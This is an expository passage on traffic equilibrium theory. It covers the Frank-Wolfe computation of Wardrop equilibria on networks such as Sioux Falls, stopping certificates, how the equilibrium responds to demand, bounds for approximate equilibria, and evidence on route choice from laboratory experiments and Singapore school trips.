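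They prove that a mixed equilibrium exists under mild conditions. On nearly parallel networks, they also prove that the link flows and each fleet's flows are unique, though infinitesimal travellers from different classes may still swap routes. According to Jacquot and Wan, an earlier paper by Wan extended Haurie and Marcotte's convergence theorem to mixed populations in which fleets split into parts of unequal size.

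If a fleet controls a share s of the traffic on Pigou's roads and the rest are infinitesimal private drivers, the private drivers all take A, since it is quicker than B as long as anyone uses B. The fleet's first-order condition is (1 − s) + 2x₁ = 1, where x₁ is its flow on A, so it sends half its vehicles down each road. If s is 1/2, private drivers take 45 minutes and the fleet's vehicles average 52.5. Everyone would take an hour without the fleet, so both groups gain, but the private drivers gain more.

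If the private drivers on Pigou's roads formed a fleet of their own, their average time would rise by 1.7 minutes to 46.7, and the rival fleet's would fall by 5.8 minutes to the same figure. The two equal fleets would each send a flow of 1/3 down A and 1/6 down B, and A would take 40 minutes. The new fleet would move a flow of 1/6 from A to B to reduce the delay to its own vehicles, but its rival would then move half as much from B to A. Klimm and Warode credit Stefano Catoni and Stefano Pallottino with the first paradox of this kind, in which a group of infinitesimal travellers does worse after a single decision-maker takes over its routing.

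## A city road network: computing the equilibrium and checking it against drivers

The Sioux Falls network is a simplified road map of the city in South Dakota. Larry LeBlanc and colleagues published it in 1975, and researchers still test traffic algorithms on it. It has 24 nodes, 76 links and 528 origin-destination pairs, with a total demand of 360,600.

Each link's travel time follows the Bureau of Public Roads formula from the first section, t(x) = t₀(1 + 0.15(x/u)⁴). The travel time is continuous, depends only on the link's own flow and strictly increases with it, so it satisfies the assumptions behind Beckmann's program. An equilibrium therefore exists, it minimises Φ, and its link flows are unique.

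The area under a link's curve is

Φₐ(x) = t₀x + 0.03 · t₀x⁵/u⁴,

while the total time that drivers spend on the link is t₀x + 0.15 · t₀x⁵/u⁴. So Φ counts all of the free-flow time but only a fifth of the delay from congestion.

### The Frank-Wolfe method

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published their method for minimising a convex function in 1956. For traffic, it starts from any feasible link flows f and repeats three steps:

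1. Calculate the time on every link at the current flows.
2. Find the quickest route for each trip at those times, and work out the link flows g that would result if everyone took it.
3. Move a fraction γ of the way from f to g, choosing the γ between 0 and 1 that makes Φ smallest.

In the second step, the method replaces Φ by its tangent at f. The slope of Φ with respect to a link's flow is the link's travel time, so minimising the tangent means minimising total travel time with each link's time fixed at its value at f. Each trip then becomes a separate shortest-route problem, even when trips share roads.

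The third step is a problem in one variable. Φ stops falling when

Σₐ tₐ(f + γ(g − f)) · (gₐ − fₐ) = 0,

or at γ = 1 if the left-hand side is still negative there. The new flow is feasible because it lies on the straight line between two feasible flows. Beckmann and McGuire's procedure for use on paper amounts to taking γ = 1 every time, which is why it can swing back and forth for ever.

This requires storing only one flow per link. Most of the work is in the second step, which requires one shortest-route search from each origin. *Stochastic Origin Frank-Wolfe for traffic assignment* (Ignashin, Yarmoshik and Raigorodskii, 2025) gives the work per step as about s · n log n for s origins and n nodes. In a detailed model nearly every node is an origin, so doubling the number of nodes more than quadruples the work.

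### Knowing when to stop

The method approaches the equilibrium without usually reaching it, so a planner needs to know how far away it is. The shortest routes from the second step supply the answer. Let

S = Σₐ tₐ(f) · (fₐ − gₐ),

which is the total time that travellers would save if each took the quickest route and all link times stayed as they are. Then Φ(f) exceeds its minimum by at most S.

To prove this, take an equilibrium f*. Because Φ is convex, it lies on or above its tangent at f, so

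Φ(f*) ≥ Φ(f) + Σₐ tₐ(f) · (f*ₐ − fₐ).

At the frozen times, no feasible flow has a smaller total time than g, so replacing f* with g cannot increase the right-hand side. This gives Φ(f*) ≥ Φ(f) − S. Correa and Stier-Moses describe this lower bound as one of the standard ways to decide when to stop.

In Braess's network, just after the middle link opens and before anyone uses it, the earlier figures give S = 78 and a true excess of 13, so the certificate is correct but six times too large. The method's second step assigns all 6 thousand drivers to the middle route, and moving a fraction γ of them there gives that route a flow of z = 6γ. Φ is lowest at z = 2, so γ = 1/3 and one iteration reaches the equilibrium. All routes then take equally long, so S is zero, which confirms that the search is over.

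Modellers usually divide S by the total travel time to get the relative gap. Here it is 78/498, or about 16 per cent, before the step.

### Why the method slows down

Most networks are less obliging. Li, Wang and Nie (2023), in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*, use an example with three parallel roads that take x, 1 + x and 2.25 + x when their flow is x, and a demand of 3. At equilibrium roads 1 and 2 carry flows of 2 and 1, both take 2, and road 3 is empty. Starting the Frank-Wolfe method from equal flows gives:

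| Steps taken | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 | Certificate S | True excess of Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.88 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The target g always puts everyone on one road. Roads 1 and 2 alternate as the quickest, and a long step towards either would overshoot, so the later steps are short: the four moves go 54, 17, 19 and 8 per cent of the way to g. Each move takes only that percentage of road 3's traffic, although road 3 should be empty. Moving all of road 3's traffic to road 1 would have reached the equilibrium in one step, but the method must take the same percentage from every road except the quickest.

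The table also shows that S can rise from one step to the next, even though Φ never does. Programs therefore keep the highest lower bound found so far.

### Faster algorithms

One remedy is the conjugate version of the method, which combines the latest g with the previous target to form a new target, so that the new step does not undo the progress of the last one. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* describes a biconjugate version, which takes account of the previous two steps and is even faster.

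Other algorithms store more than the link flows. One that stores the routes in use can move traffic directly from a slow route to a quick one, as was necessary with the three roads. Bar-Gera's algorithm works on the traffic from one origin at a time. In 2010, Correa and Stier-Moses ranked it among the most efficient, but noted that most commercial packages still used Frank-Wolfe, whose accuracy planners considered good enough. According to Ignashin and colleagues, the more accurate algorithms need more memory or are complicated to program.

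Their own method keeps the simple steps but searches for shortest routes from only a random sample of origins at each step. It has to store each origin's traffic separately so that it can move some origins' traffic without changing the rest. In their experiments it clearly outperformed the classical method on large networks, and by a smaller margin on small ones. After many steps k, the expected excess of Φ is still at most proportional to 1/k, so guaranteeing ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many steps.

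The equilibrium on a network as small as Sioux Falls can now be computed very accurately. Wang and colleagues used a route-based method to bring the relative gap below 10⁻¹², and their link flows agree with the published reference solution to within 6 parts in a trillion. Graphics processors can speed up the computation on larger networks. *DiLLSUE* (2026) solves a related model, the stochastic user equilibrium, in which travellers misjudge travel times at random, so slower routes keep some traffic. With the same algorithm and a relative gap below 10⁻⁷, a graphics processor was three times as fast as a 32-core conventional processor on a Barcelona network. It was slower on Sioux Falls because the network is too small to use it fully.

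### How the equilibrium responds to demand

Planners never know demand exactly, so a forecast is of little use if a small error in demand changes it drastically. *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2023) cites examples by Englert and colleagues in which an arbitrarily small increase in demand replaces every route in use, although the link flows barely change. Englert and colleagues also proved that if travel times are polynomials of degree d and a single demand grows by a factor 1 + ε, the trip time grows by a factor of at most (1 + ε)ᵈ. The Bureau of Public Roads formula has degree 4, so 1 per cent more traffic lengthens the trip by at most 4.1 per cent.

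Trip times change continuously with demand, but their slope can jump when drivers start or stop using a route. In Braess's network with the middle link open, each extra thousand drivers an hour adds 21 minutes to the trip while only the middle route is in use, 2.4 minutes while all three routes are in use, and 5.5 minutes once the middle route is empty.

The slope is larger on the side where fewer routes are in use, because additional drivers have fewer routes to spread across. O'Hare and colleagues noticed the same pattern in simulations of the price of anarchy. Cominetti and colleagues proved it for the price of anarchy and for total travel time when all demands grow in proportion. They also give an example where the pattern fails because demands grow at different rates.

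Wang and colleagues study all the demands at once. For Sioux Falls, a demand pattern is a point in a 528-dimensional space. They prove that the price of anarchy is a smooth function of demand wherever small changes in demand leave the set of routes in use unchanged. The kinks together have zero volume, so a random demand pattern almost never falls on one. If every link's travel time is either constant or has a positive slope at every flow, the kinks lie on countably many surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space. The Bureau of Public Roads formula does not quite meet this condition, because its slope is zero on an empty road, but the kinks they computed for Sioux Falls still form curved sheets of this kind.

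Three of their findings are useful for reading a forecast:

- Kinks are common. With straight-line travel times in place of the fourth power, they found 247 as all the Sioux Falls demands grew in proportion.
- A kink need not come from the trip whose demand is changing. When they increased only the traffic from node 10 to node 16, those drivers stayed on the direct link throughout. The price of anarchy had a kink at a demand of about 6,421, where drivers from node 4 to node 16 abandoned one of their routes, and another at about 6,654, where drivers from node 10 to node 7 began to use a second route.
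- A change of routes need not produce a kink. In a version of Braess's network, they arranged for the middle route to be empty on a set of demands that contains no interval but has positive total length. Each of these demands is a point where the set of routes in use changes, yet the trip time is infinitely smooth.

When each link's travel time is a linear function αx + β of its flow x, the system optimum changes routes at half the demand at which the equilibrium does. This is because the marginal time at flow x, 2αx + β, equals the ordinary travel time at flow 2x. In Braess's network, the equilibrium stops using the middle link when demand reaches 8.89, and the system optimum stops using it at 4.44.

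### Routes that are only approximately quickest

A computed equilibrium is slightly inexact, and drivers don't always choose exactly the quickest route. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) examines how much these deviations can affect total travel time when every route in use may take up to 1 + ε times as long as the quickest one.

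If ten copies of Pigou's two roads are placed end to end, everyone takes the congestible road in each copy at equilibrium, and the trip takes ten hours. If instead a different tenth of the drivers takes the constant road in each copy, each congestible road carries nine tenths of the traffic and takes 0.9 hours, so every driver's trip takes 9 · 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. The quickest route, which uses only the congestible roads, would take 9 hours. So when all drivers accept a route about 1 per cent slower than the quickest, each saves 9 per cent of the equilibrium travel time.

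In general the possible change is of order √ε, and for straight-line times a short argument shows why total time cannot fall by more. Let f be the equilibrium with link times t and total time C, and f′ the approximate one with times t′. The saving is T − R, where

T = Σₐ fₐ(tₐ − t′ₐ) and R = Σₐ (f′ₐ − fₐ)t′ₐ.

T is what drivers would gain if they kept their old routes but had the new times, and R is what they lose by changing routes to produce those times. We can assume T is positive, since otherwise nothing is saved. Every route in f′ is within a factor 1 + ε of the quickest, so R is at most εC. R is also at least Σₐ (f′ₐ − fₐ)(t′ₐ − tₐ), because f is an equilibrium and so the total travel time at the old times is at least as large for f′ as for f. If a link's time plotted against its flow is a straight line through or above the origin, cutting the time by a fraction q requires cutting the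 flow by at least q, so the link contributes at least q²fₐtₐ to this sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these contributions total at least T²/C. Hence T²/C ≤ εC, so T, and therefore the saving, is at most √ε · C.

For polynomials of degree d, Cheng and Jiang prove that total time can rise or fall by about √(dε) of its equilibrium value when the tolerance ε is small, and that no better bound holds for networks in general. With degree four and a tolerance of 1 per cent, their exact bound allows a fall of about 17 per cent. Changes of order √ε occur even on Braess-like networks where no route has more than three links. The range is much narrower on networks with one origin and one destination that are built only by joining roads end to end or side by side. There, total time can rise by at most a fraction ε and fall by at most about hε, where h is the number of links on the longest route.

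The general bounds also apply to a solver's relative gap. Their proofs need the tolerance to hold only for the sum of travellers' times, not for each route, and a small relative gap is a tolerance on that sum. With the Bureau of Public Roads formula, a gap of 10⁻⁴ guarantees total time to within about 2 per cent, and a gap of 10⁻¹² guarantees it to within about two parts in a million.

### Route choice in the laboratory

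Laboratory experiments let researchers set the travel times, so they know exactly where the equilibrium is. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had groups of 18 people choose between a main road and a side road for 200 rounds, and paid them more for shorter trips. At equilibrium, 12 take the main road and 6 the side road. After each round, people in half of the sessions learned only their own travel time, and people in the other half learned both roads' times.

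The average numbers on the two roads were very close to 12 and 6. But the numbers kept fluctuating until the end, though less when people saw the travel times on both roads. The theory predicts some fluctuation if people randomise. If each of the 18 people independently chose the main road with probability 2/3, the number on it would have a standard deviation of 2.

*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) tested Braess's paradox by having people repeatedly choose routes on networks with and without an added link. With experience, the division of the group among the routes approached the equilibrium, although individual choices did not settle in the same way. The added link did make trips more costly.

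Both experiments support Wardrop's condition as a description of total flows but not of individuals. Li and colleagues report that in Mahmassani and Liu's virtual commuting experiment (1999), travellers switched routes only if the time saved exceeded some threshold. A model with such thresholds has many equilibria, and Cheng and Jiang's bounds show how far apart their total travel times could be.

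### School trips in Singapore

In a real city nobody knows the travel-time functions exactly, and people choose among far more than two roads. *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) analysed the morning trips to school of 15,875 Singapore students, 9,352 of whom had at least two recorded trips. As part of a national science project, the students carried sensors that recorded their position every 13 seconds for up to four days.

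More than 60 per cent of students used the same main means of transport every recorded morning, and about 94 per cent of those also took the same route. This shows that traffic was steady, which an equilibrium requires, but habit alone would produce the same figures.

To test whether the routes were quick, Monnot and colleagues compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left within the same 20 minutes and travelled to the same school by the same means, either car or public transport. They measured how much longer each student took than the fastest in the group. Excluding the fastest students, the median difference was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean about 6 minutes, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. For 95 per cent of students the difference was at most 22 minutes.

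At a Wardrop equilibrium these differences would be zero. They are partly measurement error, since neighbours may walk different distances to the bus and the fastest trip in a group is partly luck. The comparison also misses any quick route that no student in the group took, so the true loss could be larger.

As further evidence of consistency, Monnot and colleagues report that the same student was fastest every day in about half of the groups they could follow for two or more days. This evidence is weak because most groups were probably pairs (the 3,113 groups contained 7,674 trips), and in a pair followed for two days, the same student would be fastest on both days half the time by chance alone.

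To estimate the effect of congestion, the study compared recorded travel times with the best times on empty roads from Google's route planner. The ratio was 1.34. No system optimum can be faster than empty roads, so the price of anarchy for these trips is at most 1.34, far below the worst case of 2.15 for the Bureau of Public Roads formula. But 57 per cent of the students used public transport, for which the ratio was 1.18. For students who went by car, whose choices the routing model describes best, it was 1.86, which gives a much weaker bound.

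*How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, another 2017 paper by the same authors on these data, estimates the price of anarchy at between 1.11 and 1.22. Zhang and colleagues inferred demand and travel-time functions from recorded speeds on roads in eastern Massachusetts and found an average price of anarchy of about 1.5.

### Drivers who add up their experience

The experiments make it hard to believe that every driver knows the time on every route and always chooses correctly. Even if drivers were perfectly rational, the explanation would have a gap, which the economist John Harsanyi pointed out for games in general. On the three parallel roads, twice as many drivers take road 1 as road 2 at equilibrium, but because both take equally long, no driver has a reason to preserve that ratio.

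Li and colleagues propose a way for imperfect drivers to reach the equilibrium and stay there. Each driver keeps a running total sₖ for every route k. Every day the driver adds that day's travel time on each route, perhaps multiplied by a weight η, to the route's total, and then chooses route k with probability proportional to e^(−r·sₖ). The parameter r measures how strongly the totals influence the choice, so a driver with a small r often takes routes with high totals.

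Suppose drivers on the three roads start with totals of zero and use η = 1 and r = 0.25. On the first day they spread evenly, and the roads take 1, 2 and 3.25. Road 1 then has the best total, and its share rises to 43 per cent the next day. After about 12 days the shares are close to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Roads 1 and 2 now take equally long, so their totals grow at the same rate and the difference between them stays at about 2.8, which keeps the ratio of their shares at two to one. Road 3 remains slower, so its total falls further behind every day and its share shrinks towards zero.

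In earlier models, drivers averaged past travel times instead of adding them up. If such a process settles, roads that take equally long have equal averages and therefore equal shares of traffic, so it cannot settle at a two-to-one split. It leads to a stochastic user equilibrium, where some traffic always remains on road 3.

Li and colleagues prove that the adding-up process converges to a Wardrop equilibrium from any starting totals if η stays constant and small enough relative to r, or if η falls to zero slowly enough. The travel times must be monotone, and if traffic on one link delays traffic on another, these effects must not be too asymmetric. In their tests on a small network, the process converged in under 30 days with η = 1 and r = 1, but diverged with r = 2.5.

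When Li and colleagues divided travellers into four classes with r from 0.01 to 10, the link flows were the same as with identical travellers. The least sensitive class spread almost evenly over four routes, while the most sensitive used only two. This matches the laboratory pattern, in which total flows are orderly but individual choices are not, though Li and colleagues do not claim that people really choose this way. The model also assumes that drivers learn each day's travel time on every route, including those they did not take.

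### Which route flows result

On a network like Sioux Falls, equilibrium link flows are unique but route flows are not. Between 557 and 770 routes carry traffic, depending on which equilibrium route flows we choose. Li and colleagues ran their process from 2,000 random starting points, and all 770 routes remained in use every time. Standard algorithms usually find only some of the 770 routes.

The starting totals determine how drivers divide among those routes. Li and colleagues illustrate this on two parallel roads followed by two more, as in the earlier example of non-unique route flows. With their travel times, 60 and 40 per cent of drivers take the two roads in the first pair, and 30 and 70 per cent take the two in the second. From the 2,000 random starts, the process reached many different divisions of drivers among the four routes. Starting from zero, it gave route shares of 42, 28,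 18 and 12 per cent, as if drivers chose their second road independently of their first.

This is because a route's total is then the sum of its roads' totals, so e^(−r·sₖ) is a product with one factor for each road. The two choices are therefore independent on every day, and also in the limit.

These shares also have the largest entropy of any equilibrium. The entropy of route shares pₖ is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is larger the more evenly drivers spread out. Li and colleagues asked whether starting from zero always selects the largest-entropy equilibrium. It does whenever the link flows are unique and the process converges. Let pₖ be the route shares of any equilibrium and qₖ the shares on some day of the process. Since ln qₖ is a sum of link terms plus a constant for each trip, the average of −ln qₖ over all travellers, weighted by p, depends only on p's link flows, which are the same for every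 equilibrium. By Gibbs' inequality, this average is at least the entropy of p. As q approaches its limit, the average approaches the entropy of that limit, so no other equilibrium can have a larger entropy.
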